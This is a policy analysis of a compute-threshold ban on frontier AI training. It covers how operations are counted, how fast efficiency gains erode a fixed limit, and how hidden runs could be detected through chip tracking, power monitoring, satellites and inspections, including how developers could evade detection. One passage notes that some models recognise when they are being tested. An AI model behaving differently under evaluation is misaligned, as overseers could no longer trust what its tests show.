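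The risk that a ban becomes permanent depends partly on how it ends. Congress could set a narrow ban to expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers voted to renew it, whereas MIRI's agreement has no end date.

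## Which training would count, and how long a threshold would keep its meaning

Even a ban that expires after a year or two has to define exactly what it forbids, and Villasenor doubted that anyone could write such a definition without leaving loopholes. Most of the loopholes concern which operations count towards the limit. A fixed limit also allows stronger models over time, because improved training methods let developers do more with the same compute.

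### Two ways of counting

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide the most detailed official rules, explaining how developers should add up compute for the AI Act's 10^25 threshold. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

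A much stricter rule would count every computation in a model's causal history. The total would include the training of any earlier model the developer started from, the training of any model that wrote part of the training data, and so on back to a fixed date, such as September 2021. A new model's total would start from zero only if its parameters began as random numbers and all its training data provably existed before that date.

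| Activity | Commission's guidelines | Full causal history |
|---|---|---|
| Further training by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Further training by another firm | The firm takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Counts, together with all the original training |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, except the training of separate models that grade the answers | Counts, including the grading models |
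| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data are public | Counts, together with the training of the model that wrote the data |
| Distillation | The teacher's own training does not count | The teacher's own training counts |
| Failed experiments | Do not count if only people learned from them | Count on a literal reading, because they shaped the final run |

The causal-history rule closes most loopholes, but hardly anyone could comply with it. The web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots, so a university that trained a small model on recent web pages would inherit the compute of every large model that had written some of them. If GPT-6 Astra was among those models, the university would be over a 10^26 limit before it started training. A rule meant for about five companies would then restrict nearly everyone who trains a language model. The Commission leaves public synthetic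 data out of its count partly because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public data.

The Commission's method is practical, but it is used for a law under which a mistake usually results in a late notification. It lets developers report estimates that are off by up to 30%. A company that reported 8 × 10^25 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^26, which would be a crime under a ban at 10^26. One solution would be to require developers to stop at an estimate of about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so that a 30% error could not take them over the limit.

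A statute must also specify how to count operations of different precision. Chips work faster when they use shorter, less exact numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to shorter numbers.

### Runs that build on each other

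If a ban treated each training run separately, a developer could stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, save the model and call any later training a new run. The Commission prevents this by treating all later work by the developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. It also counts the compute behind any existing weights that the developer merges or reuses. MIRI's draft sets limits per run, and its definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on one model add up. If they do not, a hundred unmonitored runs of just under 10^22 FLOP could give an existing model almost ten times as much further training as the draft allows in a single run.

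Fine-tuning by another firm is harder to handle. Counting the original training would put companies such as Cursor over a low limit before they began, but ignoring it would let a second company carry on where the first had to stop. As a compromise, a ban could borrow the Commission's one-third rule to limit how much firms may modify each other's models. Under that rule, Cursor could add about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to a Kimi model trained with 4.2 × 10^24 before it took on a developer's duties. But if three firms in succession each added 30% to the version they received, the final model would have 2.2 times the original compute, and none of them would have exceeded the limit. The law would therefore also need to add up the contributions of successive firms.

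Whether a threshold counted reinforcement learning used to matter little. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much compute. They also argued that established formulas relate a model's performance only to pretraining compute, and that developers fine-tune models too often to measure the compute every time. The first argument has become weaker. Much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning, and xAI used a large amount of compute after pretraining on Grok 4. If a ban didn't count reinforcement learning, a developer could pretrain a model up to the limit and then use several times as much compute on reinforcement learning. The California and New York laws already count it. A ban should also say that the total includes the compute a model uses to produce its attempts during reinforcement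 learning, because a developer could otherwise leave it out by calling it ordinary inference.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Suppose a company uses a model with a trillion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and trains a new model with 100 billion parameters on that. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six:

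Writing the data: 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Training the new model: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Generating the synthetic data takes 33 times as much compute as training the model. Under a ban at 10^25, the project would be legal if the law ignored the compute used to generate the data and illegal if the law counted it. The Commission would count all of it, including the compute for the nine tenths of the data that the company threw away, because the company could not have selected the best samples without producing the others. Such a rule requires careful records, and the law would have to specify how to count data that a company uses for several models. The exemption for public data also means that a company could avoid counting its synthetic data by publishing it, although its competitors would then get the data for free.

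Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, which took most of the compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The Commission does not count the teacher's training. If a ban followed this approach, OpenAI could not train another model as large as GPT-6 Astra, but anyone with access to GPT-6 Astra's answers could use them to improve a smaller model. If the ban counted the teacher's training, no one could legally distil from any model above the limit. That would protect the limit better, but a small firm often can't find out how much compute a teacher took, or even whether a dataset contains its answers. A ban could instead forbid developers from knowingly training on the outputs of listed models. Under a narrow rule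 the list would be short, but the prohibition would apply to every company that trains models.

### Failed runs and narrow models

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that discards a model need not count its compute towards the next one if the only thing carried over is what people learned from the failure. This makes sense in a law about models that reach the market. Under a ban, the same rule would let a company pass the limit, study the model and then declare the run a failure. The offence should therefore be complete once a run passes the limit, whatever happens to the weights.

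Small experiments are harder to handle. If they do not count, a company can run thousands of them and keep improving its methods. If they do, officials have to decide which model's total to add them to, since one experiment may influence every later model. Capping all the computing power a company uses for research would be simpler, but the rule would then be a pace limit of the kind the AI Futures Project proposes.

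Some AI systems take a great deal of compute to train but can do only one thing, such as play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech. The Commission excludes these systems from its rules for general-purpose models even if they took 10^24 FLOP to train. It first checks whether a model took more than 10^23 FLOP and can produce language, or images or video from text. A model that meets these conditions is still outside the rules if it cannot do a wide range of tasks well. A ban at 10^24 would need a similar exemption to avoid stopping useful science. At 10^26 the exemption would hardly matter, because language models take far more compute than other kinds of model.

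A narrow model can still be dangerous, so an exemption for narrow models would need exceptions. President Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, which sells language models, points out that developers could avoid the lower threshold by limiting the amount of biological data.

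### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Even if a legislature settled all these questions, the limit would still weaken as developers found better algorithms and data. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide partly because researchers measure different things.

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pretraining, and their 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 64. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes two similar estimates. In 2025 Amodei guessed about 4, and a study of the falling prices of open models found about 3.

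The figure of 60 comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took a score on a combined index of ten benchmarks, listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to see how quickly the compute fell. Scher repeated this for a series of scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median was a 16-fold fall each year. A weighted average gave 57, which Scher rounded to 60.

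The average is higher mainly because of a few extreme results. For one score, the line implied a 30,000-fold fall each year. Grok 3 reached that score first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. The difference arose because xAI had used more compute than it needed, not because anyone had discovered a vastly better method that week. One commenter objected that such models drove the whole result. Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable.

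A direct comparison also suggests fast progress. Alibaba released two Qwen models about seven and a half months apart, and the later one did better on benchmarks with a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold fall in compute over a year. However, Alibaba may have trained the newer model more specifically for the benchmarks, and the model generates many more tokens before it answers, so some of the computation has moved from training to inference. Scher's overall guess is a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

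The Epoch AI essay, which gives the personal views of its author, Ho, estimates a factor of about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Ho, who also led the 2024 study, acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Companies rarely publish their training compute, especially for work after pretraining. The 2024 study also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Another researcher argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. A factor of 3 is probably too low for recent models because it leaves out improvements after pretraining, while the figure of 60 depends too much on a few unusual models. A factor of about 10 is a reasonable working assumption, but a law should not depend on it.

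### What this does to a fixed limit

If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years until a capability needs only a hundredth as much is:

t = ln(100) ÷ ln(r)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

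A well-funded start-up can afford a 10^24 FLOP training run. If a capability is dangerous enough to justify a ban at 10^26 FLOP, far more organisations could develop it legally one to four years later, once a 10^24 FLOP run is enough to produce it.

The largest developers would also get more out of the compute they were still allowed. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, then after one year a run just under 10^26 FLOP would match a run of about 10^27 today, slightly more than the highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra. By that measure, the leading companies would need about a year under a ban at 10^26 to legally match the strongest model they had when the ban began. At a threefold rate, they would need about two years.

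These calculations probably exaggerate how quickly a ban would lose its effect, because they use rates from a period without one. Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly others can reach a capability with little compute once somebody has reached it. Catching up is easier when there is a stronger model to learn from. Distillation helps a small model approach its teacher, but it does not by itself produce a model better than any existing one. If the strongest models stopped improving, smaller ones would gradually run out of stronger models to learn from.

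Some improvements also help mainly in larger runs. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study by Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, found that a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of language model, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The researchers found that most of the efficiency gains in pretraining over the past decade came from improvements of this kind. If they are right, capping the size of runs would also slow measured algorithmic progress. But their experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated to runs a hundred thousand times larger.

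However, Ho notes that models improved in the year before the essay even though training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data, and a ban on large training runs would leave them free to spend more.

### More capability without more training

A training limit does not cover the compute people use to run a model. With inference scaling, a model works on a problem for longer, or produces many answers and picks one. Early reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, achieved results on some science and mathematics tests that would otherwise have taken about ten times as much training compute. In the discussion of Scher's estimate, a commenter notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the benchmark index with reasoning on and 41 with it off. The same trained model can therefore be above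 or below a capability level, depending on how its user runs it.

Extra inference costs money every time, which limits its use more than a one-off training cost would. But the cost of a single harmful task may be small. Scher cites a study in which language models wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Barnett points out that a dangerous use requiring very large amounts of inference might be possible only on big clusters, which officials would already be monitoring under a strict agreement. A narrow domestic ban would not include this monitoring.

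Better software around a model can also raise its performance. Such software might let the model search documents, run programs, keep notes or check its own work. Suppose a model solves a programming problem half the time, its attempts are independent, and a test can reliably recognise a correct answer. Two attempts succeed 75% of the time and five attempts succeed 97% of the time:

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97

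The gain is smaller when a model keeps making the same mistake or when nobody can check the answer. Still, programmers can write and share such tools on ordinary computers. Even Scher and colleagues, who would restrict much AI research, would not restrict methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts. A limit on training compute would slow how fast models improve, but people would keep finding ways to do more with the models they have.

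### Distributed training

Distributed training affects a threshold differently, because it does not reduce the number of operations. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange their adjustments after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in one place. In a common form of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites combine their results only occasionally, over slower links. Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups published research in 2026 on doing this efficiently.

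If the law counts all the compute used to train a model, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds a 10^26 limit whether it takes place at one site or twenty. But distributed training can defeat rules that depend on cluster size. By MIRI's figures, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Eight such clusters could do it in three months if they lost no efficiency. To reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time, a developer would need 800 clusters, or 12,800 chips. Distributed training therefore threatens a low threshold much more than a high one.

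The MIRI draft tries to deal with this by treating chips as one cluster if their owners connect them to work together, wherever the chips are. It also limits a cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. In this form of training each site has to hold a copy of the model, so limiting memory limits the model's size. If that is not enough, governments could reduce the number of chips that people may own without monitoring. More universities and small firms would then have to register their equipment.

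### Keeping the threshold up to date

A government could lower the limit on a schedule. To keep pace with tenfold annual progress, it would have to divide the limit by ten each year.

| Years after the ban begins | Limit | Developers or models already above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 3 known developers |
| 1 | 10^25 FLOP | 13 known developers |
| 2 | 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 models by mid-2025 |
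| 3 | 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 models by May 2025 |

The Commission's definition of a general-purpose model also normally starts at the last figure. A model with about a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, is typically trained with about that much compute. In three years, a rule that applied to a few giant companies would have come to apply to most serious developers of language models.

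The schedule would probably be wrong as well. If Congress lowered the limit threefold a year but training efficiency improved tenfold, the largest legal run after two years would be equivalent to 11 times the compute lawmakers had intended to allow. An agency could adjust the limit more often, as the Commission can under the AI Act, but companies would then lobby the agency, with some good arguments. Heim and Koessler note that regulators may have reason to raise a threshold if large models prove less risky than expected, if society becomes better at dealing with attacks, or if falling costs bring too many small developers under the rules.

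A second remedy is a capability test, which would catch a small model with dangerous abilities. The AI Act already allows something similar, since the Commission can apply the Act's stricter rules to a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are comparable with those of the most advanced models. Cohere suggests a threshold that moves automatically, covering the models that score near the top of regularly updated benchmarks. This would keep up with progress, but it would always cover some models, even if none were dangerous.

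To find the strong small models, officials would have to test many weak ones too. They might test only models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but that would still cover far more developers than a 10^26 ban. They also could not test a model until its training had begun, so the rule would have to let inspectors stop a run partway through. That would require inspectors at many more companies than a simple compute limit does.

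Restricting research would address the cause of the problem, and Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. It would also broaden the rule the most, because it would apply to people who own hardly any chips. A rule with a serious research ban could no longer leave universities and small companies alone.

Lawmakers could instead accept that the limit will weaken and keep the ban short. At the slowest rate in the table, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under a 10^26 limit after one year. At the middle rate, so would a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today. A one-year ban at a fixed limit could still delay the largest models without covering more developers, but a narrow ban meant to last five years would need at least one of the broader measures.

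### Compute as a first filter

Cohere argues, more basically, that compute is a poor guide to capability and capability a poor guide to risk. Good data and clever training after the first run can make a small model better than a large one. The risk also depends on what is in the data, what safety training the developer has done and how people use the model. Cohere compares compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage alone, when the same wattage might power a refrigerator or run through a loose live wire. It also warns that companies would design models to stay just below a threshold, and that officials might neglect immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

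Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument, since it builds smaller models than the leading American companies and competes partly on efficiency. Two of its main examples of small models beating larger ones are its own Command R+ and Aya 23. The examples may be accurate, but they prove less than Cohere suggests. Aya 23 outperformed BLOOM, a 2022 model with about 20 times as many parameters, which mainly shows how much methods had improved in two years. The comparison also uses parameters rather than compute, and a model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. The European Commission lists a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and one with 3.8 billion that took only 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model was trained on about eleven times as much text.

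Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy and defend it only as a first filter. Officials would test the models it selects and decide what safeguards each needs. If the filter selects a harmless model, its developer loses some time and money on reports and tests. Other laws can deal with smaller models that cause harm in particular uses.

This argument supports a reporting law well, but a moratorium much less so. A ban gives officials no second stage in which to correct the filter's mistakes. It would stop a safe 2 × 10^26 run and allow a dangerous one at 5 × 10^25. Supporters can reply that no reliable second stage exists yet, because current tests cannot show that a very capable model is safe, and that a crude limit is better than none while researchers develop better tests. That reply supports a temporary ban with a high threshold. The law could still use the threshold as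 a first filter if it let developers exceed the limit after passing an agreed safety test. The ban would then be a licensing system, and its fairness would depend on a test that does not yet exist.

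## Whether a violation could be detected

A compute limit is only useful if somebody would notice a developer going over it. The main evidence would be hardware. A large training run needs thousands of chips, and somebody has to make them, sell them, house them and supply them with electricity. At 40% of its rated speed for 100 days, one H100 completes:

10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

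Dividing a limit by this figure gives the number of chips a developer would need to reach it.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power for the servers | Cost at $50,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | $15 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | $150 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | $1.5 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | $15 billion |

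The power column uses an estimate of about one kilowatt for each H100 and its share of the server, from Parshall (2026), *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Cooling adds another 30% to 110%.

Newer chips reduce the number needed. Nvidia's B200 does the work of about 2.25 H100s, so a 10^26 run would take about 13,000 of them, though it would use only about 30% less power. A developer can also halve the number of chips by taking twice as long, and roughly halve it again by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s using 8-bit numbers could complete even a 10^27 run in two years.

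### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure that monitored sites obey the rule, that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and that no existing chips stay hidden. As a last resort, governments could cut the power to a monitored site or halt production of new chips. But they can't shut down a cluster they haven't found, so the search for hidden chips would be the first task to fail as the compute limit was lowered.

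A temporary American ban on five companies would depend mostly on watching sites whose addresses are public. A worldwide halt would require all three tasks, because one hidden site could defeat it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible, leaving aside legal and commercial obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's work.

### Watching known developers

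A company under a limit of 10^26 operations could still train smaller models, so inspectors would have to establish how much computing went into each one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The company keeps a register of what its chips do, and inspectors check the entries, for example by rerunning some of the work. The company then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run.

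How much time it can leave unexplained depends on its size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. In 100 days, at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations. A forbidden run would take up the following share of that total:

| Limit | OpenAI at the end of 2025 | Developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
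| 10^26 FLOP | 1.7% | 29% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.17% | 2.9% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.017% | 0.29% |

A higher limit gives inspectors more room for error. But at a company as large as OpenAI, even a 10^26 run is a small part of total computing, and its share shrinks whenever the company adds chips. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre by computing power that Epoch AI lists, could complete such a run in about two days, so monthly visits would not be enough to catch it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that checks based on samples and approximations may fail to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. So at the largest developers, a narrow rule saves work mainly because there are few companies to inspect, while the all-inference pause would also make each inspection simpler.

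In a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence work. Each could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a company would have to evade every one that inspectors used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to working. The simplest checks are ready, but the most informative ones need years of work.

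| Check | What inspectors would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used which chips, and for how long | Usable now, but they omit hardware that a developer owns |
| Power meters at a site | Roughly how much computing goes on there | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Whether the company is hiding something | Usable now, with uncertain results |
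| Rerunning samples of declared work | Whether the register is accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | What the chips are working on | Still at the design stage |
| Secure operation counters inside chips | How much computing each chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to become widespread |

Billing records are particularly useful because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could still divide its work among several cloud companies, so somebody would have to combine those companies' records. The H100 also has counters that track operations, but its designers meant them for finding faults,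 and a determined owner could tamper with them. The counters might be good enough for domestic checks on companies that cooperate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for recording a cluster's traffic, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

Researchers have made more progress with power readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of the power use of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran one of 17 language models or one of 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from inference and from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for training in the power use of a whole site. Training repeats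 the same steps, which gives its power use a regular rhythm that inference lacks.

A detection method with 97% accuracy would still get about 300 of 10,000 recordings wrong, so inspectors could use a reading to decide where to look but not to prove a violation. In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had published a false alarm rate for this kind of detection, or systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Gargiulo and Kulp have since begun such tests. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise as training, because much of it consists of inference. A 10^26 limit would still allow some training, so an inspector who detects training also has to find out how much of it went into one model.

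The best detection technology is not ready, so inspectors would have to rely on physical access, which Scher and Thiergart point out can often take its place. Scher notes that the American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power station in the country since 1978. A government could do the same at a handful of AI companies. Scher models whistleblower rewards on the American financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues think the success of such a programme would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. A large run at a frontier company would probably involve many employees, while a secret government project could choose its staff more carefully.

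### Following new chips

New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as suppliers of that memory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips.

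Packaging and memory production are probably the best places to count AI chips. In 2025, four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processors, according to Epoch AI. An inspector at a packaging plant would therefore see mostly AI chips, but one counting processors would have to separate AI chips from a much larger number made for other products.

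Secret factories are not a serious worry yet. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for frontier AI chips today, and Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. If a government recorded where each new chip went, its register would also become useful quickly. Suppose the world's total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips do. Even if the register contained no older chips, it would cover 60% of the total after one year and 84% after two:

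1 − 1/2.5 = 0.60

1 − 1/2.5² = 0.84

But the older chips would still exist, and they could be enough for a forbidden run even as a small share of the total. Barnett expects smuggled chips to be especially hard to trace because they leave no proper sales records. Governments might also buy extra chips before an agreement began, or refuse to let inspectors count those at military sites.

Chips that report their own location would help, but Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away. They hoped engineers could develop a separate security device for existing chips in one to two years, then produce and install it in about another year. Inspectors would have to find those chips before anyone could install the device.

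### Looking for hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers had identified the sites that housed 15% of them. The 15% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites in November 2025. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing power. A small research group using public sources nearly tripled its coverage in ten months, so the 15% figure is weak evidence of what a government could find.

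Researchers know more about who owns the chips than about where they are. They have traced 15.7 million chips to a company, and five American technology companies own 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A 10^26 FLOP training run would need only 3% of a million H100s for 100 days, so sales records are not enough to rule one out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also excludes smuggled chips from its estimates for China.

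Satellites can find the largest sites. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four smaller ones. The main clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a fairly small building but needs cooling towers or large chillers that would look out of place there. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

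At the speed used above, 10,000 H100s complete about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in three days and 10^25 in a month, but would need more than nine months to reach 10^26. Satellites are therefore far more useful for enforcing a 10^26 limit than a 10^24 limit, which a hidden site just too small for them to find could break more than 30 times in 100 days.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public images and assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts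 and notes that images show buildings, generators and cooling equipment but not the chips inside. Images can also show construction before a site starts operating, which gives a government more time to respond.

Electricity records could reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less electricity when closed. In one sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had power use as steady as a cluster's would be. Electricity companies already look for hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts by Parshall's estimate. The electricity company compared the power entering each part of its network with the amount recorded on customers' meters, and cut annual theft by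 more than 80%.

A cluster inside a larger business would be harder to notice, so Parshall also calculates how many random inspections it would take to find one. Suppose a developer divides a 10^26 run among 130 clusters of 16 chips, which could be at any of 235,000 suitable sites in the United States. The chance that n visits miss every cluster is about:

(1 − 130/235,000)^n

This falls to 5% after roughly 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year for two years. By comparison, the American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Dividing a run into more pieces makes each piece less conspicuous but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Each extra site also needs repairs, so more people learn the secret.

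Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a cluster of 100 chips. Parshall reaches a more hopeful estimate by also considering when a building uses power and by adding inspections. But the estimate assumes trustworthy meters, inspectors who can enter any suitable building, and inspections that never miss a cluster. It also excludes sites that generate their own power. These assumptions are more reasonable if the US government is looking for private violators at home than if it is looking for a state project in China.

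### Checking a ban on research

If a government also banned research, violations would be much harder to detect. Many of the innovations that Scher cites needed only around 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP training run, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of the size needed for such work.

Scher's 28 possible checks cover four problems: finding secret projects, supervising known laboratories, monitoring declared chips, and keeping research methods and capable models from spreading. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work are ready to use and would probably be the best ways to find secret projects. International inspectors could also have the right to search a site at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already request such inspections, and the host country cannot refuse them, but no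 member has ever requested one.

At known laboratories, an AI system could read all the code and tell inspectors only about possible violations, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. They would have to make sure the laboratory submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the system. They could also test models for improvements that permitted work did not explain. But researchers cannot predict accurately how good a model will be, and some models recognise when they are being tested, so an unexpected score would only justify further investigation.

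A more promising check would be for inspectors to review the code for every run on the large clusters and look for undeclared methods, since new ideas need to be tested at full scale. A secret team could still make a discovery with a few chips, but would find it harder to use.

A secret project would be easier to detect while people do the research. Barnett thinks other governments might notice if many of the best researchers disappeared into a secret programme. If AI systems could do the work alone, a secret project would need chips but hardly any researchers who might report it. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. A narrower rule that left research legal would not need this verification, but continued research would make its compute limit less effective over time.

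### Where a narrow rule loses its advantage

The chance of catching a hidden run depends partly on how long the developer is willing to wait. Over two years, with 8-bit arithmetic, a 10^26 run needs only 2,000 H100s. With cooling they would draw about 3 megawatts, so satellites would probably miss them. But the developer would be using old chips and methods by the end, while a rival who started later could use better ones. Parshall uses a formula for the longest run worth starting, based on the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, in the efficiency of training methods and in spending. At recent rates of 1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold, it gives:

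1 ÷ (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.375 years, or 4.5 months

A secret project might not be able to increase its spending, in which case the longest worthwhile run lasts about eight and a half months. Finishing a 10^26 run in that time takes about 11,000 H100s, or half as many with 8-bit arithmetic, so it is unclear whether satellites would find the site. If a worldwide halt slowed research and chip development, the longest worthwhile run would last about two years. A successful halt would therefore make small, slow, hidden runs more worthwhile, whereas a violator of a narrow rule would have reason to finish sooner and so use more chips.

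The following comparison includes Parshall's estimates for a two-year training run that a developer splits among small sites to make it as hard as possible to find. The number of visits gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one site within the two years.

| Limit | H100s for a 100-day run | H100s for a two-year run | Random visits needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 20,000 | 800 |
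| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 2,000 | 6,700 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 20 | More than 90,000 |

The last figure extends Parshall's method to a run that needs only two clusters of 16 chips. A 95% chance of detection may also be too low. If a developer expects to gain 99 times as much from a forbidden model as it would lose from the penalty, it has a reason to cheat unless the chance of being caught is at least 99%. Detecting a 10^26 run with that probability would take about 9,800 visits a year instead of about 6,700.

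The evidence supports the claim that a narrow rule is easier to monitor when the threshold is 10^26 operations, at least within the United States. Inspectors would have few companies to watch, cloud companies could supply records, and a hidden run would need either a site large enough for satellites to find or many smaller sites with people to maintain them. Violations would be hardest to detect at the largest known companies, where a forbidden run could use less than 2% of a company's chip time. Detecting one there would require inspectors who stayed on site.

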